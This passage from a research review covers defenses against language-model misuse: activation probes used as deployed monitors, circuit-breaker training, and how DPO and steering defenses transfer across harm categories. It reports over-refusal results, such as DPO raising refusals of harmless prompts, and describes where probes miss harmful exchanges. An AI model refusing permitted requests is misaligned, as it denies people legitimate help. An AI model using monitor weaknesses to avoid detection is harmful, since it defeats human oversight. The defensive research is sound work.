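Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score over the 16 tokens ending at token $t$. Training also penalizes uneven scores within harmless conversations, to discourage isolated spikes.

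The top-eight rule is described as requiring several windows to agree, but a single high-scoring token can fill all eight places. The windows overlap almost completely, so that token raises 16 of them by the same amount. The rule may still help by changing what the probe learns.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the new probing method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes that also work while the model is writing. The baseline AUROC was already 97.4%, which again shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful exchanges at the low false-alarm rates a deployed monitor needs. However, the false-alarm rate is specific to each test set, and one of the two main biological tests took its harmless examples from ordinary chatbot conversations, which are much easier to recognize as harmless than conversations between biologists.

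The best place to read the signal also differed by subject. For chemical misuse, MLP outputs worked best in all three models, beating the residual stream by 6.6 to 12 points on a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates. For biological misuse, attention outputs worked best in Llama and Gemma, and MLP outputs worked best in Qwen, but these beat the residual stream by a smaller 1.5 to 3.6 points.

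This could reflect a difference in how models process the two dangers, or a difference in the training data. The biological probes learned from an existing collection of attacks, while a language model wrote the chemical examples from a list of rules, invented speakers and situations. A developer should still compare probes at several points in the model for each subject, since a probe on the residual stream may miss information the model encodes.

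For each chemical scenario, He and colleagues generated both a request for prohibited information and a legitimate question on a related topic. Training data needs to cover harmless examples like these as much as harmful ones. Even with both kinds, their probes did worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes for the same problem with matched requests, where harmful assistance and legitimate analysis concern the same material. In its clearest cases, probes that ranked their original data well ranked the matched requests much less well. Resetting the threshold didn't remove the errors, because the probes scored some legitimate requests above harmful ones.

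### Starting from a handful of examples

A separate probe for each harm requires examples of each harm, which may be scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes work with one to ten positive examples and plenty of negative ones. Their tasks were detecting spam emails and dishonest answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about categories of harm.

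For the five best kinds of probe, training with all the available negatives worked better than with equal numbers of each class. On the spam task, which had 1,750 negatives, using them all raised the catch rate at 1% false alarms by an average of 9.3 percentage points. On the honesty task, which had 340 negatives, the gain was 3.4 points.

The variance of a difference in means suggests why extra negatives help, and why they can't replace positives. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples and a scatter of $\sigma^2$ in each class, it is

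$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

along any one axis. With five of each, this comes to $0.4\sigma^2$. Raising the negatives to 1,750 lowers it to about $0.2\sigma^2$, and no further number of negatives will take it below that. The benefit should also shrink as positives become more common, and with 50 to 150 positives the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples. Performance fell when the number of positives reached 10 or 20 times the original, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's writing style.

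A developer with five real examples of an unfamiliar misuse could probably build a useful first detector, but it might not work on the same misuse in another form. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the large negative set lowered the catch rate by 3.1 points. Harm categories may also be harder to detect than spam. Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes on ten harmful prompts each, and the probes gave high scores to words that had nothing to do with harm.

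### Training a model on a single category

Other defenses change the model itself. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced the circuit breakers that appeared earlier in connection with long conversations. Training compares the model's activations $h_{\text{new}}$ with those of a frozen copy, $h_{\text{old}}$. The losses for harmful and harmless text are

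$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \|h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\|$$

The harmful loss reaches zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, so the model can no longer continue the text as it did before. The harmless loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. If different harms share part of their representation, disrupting the representation of one harm should partly disrupt those of the others.

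Zou and colleagues split their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each defense worked well on its own category. Training on broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, carried over to the other categories better than training on cybercrime did. They concluded that protection depends largely on how close the training data is to the harm being tested.

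That fits a shared core with category-specific parts. But a broad category probably contains examples that resemble the other five, so its advantage could come from coverage alone, as with the averaged detector in the table above.

Guan and colleagues ran a newer version of the test, with different training methods, on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained defenses on cybercrime, physical harm or toxicity (insults, manipulation and discrimination), then tested them on every category. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of safe and unsafe answers transferred better overall than the other defenses, which were forms of steering.

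The table shows how often Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers after training on toxicity alone. Every prompt included instructions meant to suppress refusal. "Mean steering" adds the difference in means between safe and unsafe answers, and "probe steering" adds the direction of a trained probe.

| Requests tested | No defense | DPO | Mean steering | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 58.2% | 33.8% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
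| Physical harm | 45.3% | 32.0% | 43.6% | 46.2% |
| Toxicity | 20.0% | 12.0% | 17.8% | 18.7% |

DPO on toxicity reduced harmful answers about cybercrime by 42%, slightly more than the 40% reduction for toxicity. Training on physical harm lowered the rate of harmful answers about physical harm to 30.2%. Training on toxicity worked almost as well, but training on cybercrime lowered the rate only to 40.0%. This again makes cybercrime look like a narrow category, but the weaker result may be due to the smaller dataset, since Guan and colleagues had 787 pairs of answers for cybercrime and used 1,500 for each of the other categories.

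The steering results are weak evidence about whether the harms are separate. Steering with a toxicity direction barely reduced toxic answers, so there was hardly any protection that could have transferred to other kinds of harm.

DPO may simply have taught the model to refuse more, which would explain the results without a single harm signal. When Guan and colleagues trained the same small model on a larger mixture of harms, it refused 69.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 47.6%. In Llama the rate fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, so DPO doesn't always have this side effect. A test of transfer should also measure refusals of harmless requests in the new category, because a model that refuses every question about computers would get a perfect score on harmful cybercrime prompts.

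In ordinary safety training, categories of harm are more often rare than absent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests a method that changes the order in which a model sees the training examples. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the method lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. The rarer categories improved more in percentage points, as the paper reports, but the proportional reductions were nearly the same, at 75% and 73%. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, and the rate of harmful answers to them still fell from 24.2% to 3.8%.

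### Where to intervene

These results make sense if models recognize different harms through partly different signals but refuse harmful requests in similar ways. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often acts on refusal representations shared across many subjects. This could explain why preference training on toxicity also affects responses about cybercrime, while a detector built from one category can miss half of another. The weights that Orgad and colleagues removed also worked across categories, and they too affect the model's answers more than its ability to recognize harm.

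A developer who has data on only one harm can therefore expect more from training the model's answers than from building a detector. The protection is less certain for harms the model doesn't recognize, since nothing may trigger the refusal. Training that links harmfulness and refusal, like that of Chua and colleagues, has the same weakness if its harmfulness direction comes from one category. The loss would strengthen the signal for that category and might leave the others almost unchanged.

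A developer building a detector should start with a few dozen examples of every harm that matters, along with harmless requests on the same subjects. A single direction averaged over all the harms is a reasonable default. Separate detectors add false alarms, but they are worth it for harms whose directions are nearly perpendicular to the rest, which may include the unsafe tool use that Jiao and Anderson studied, and for harms where a miss would be especially dangerous, such as biological weapons. With either design, the developer can estimate how well the detector will catch an unforeseen harm by training it without one category at a time and measuring how much of that category it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.
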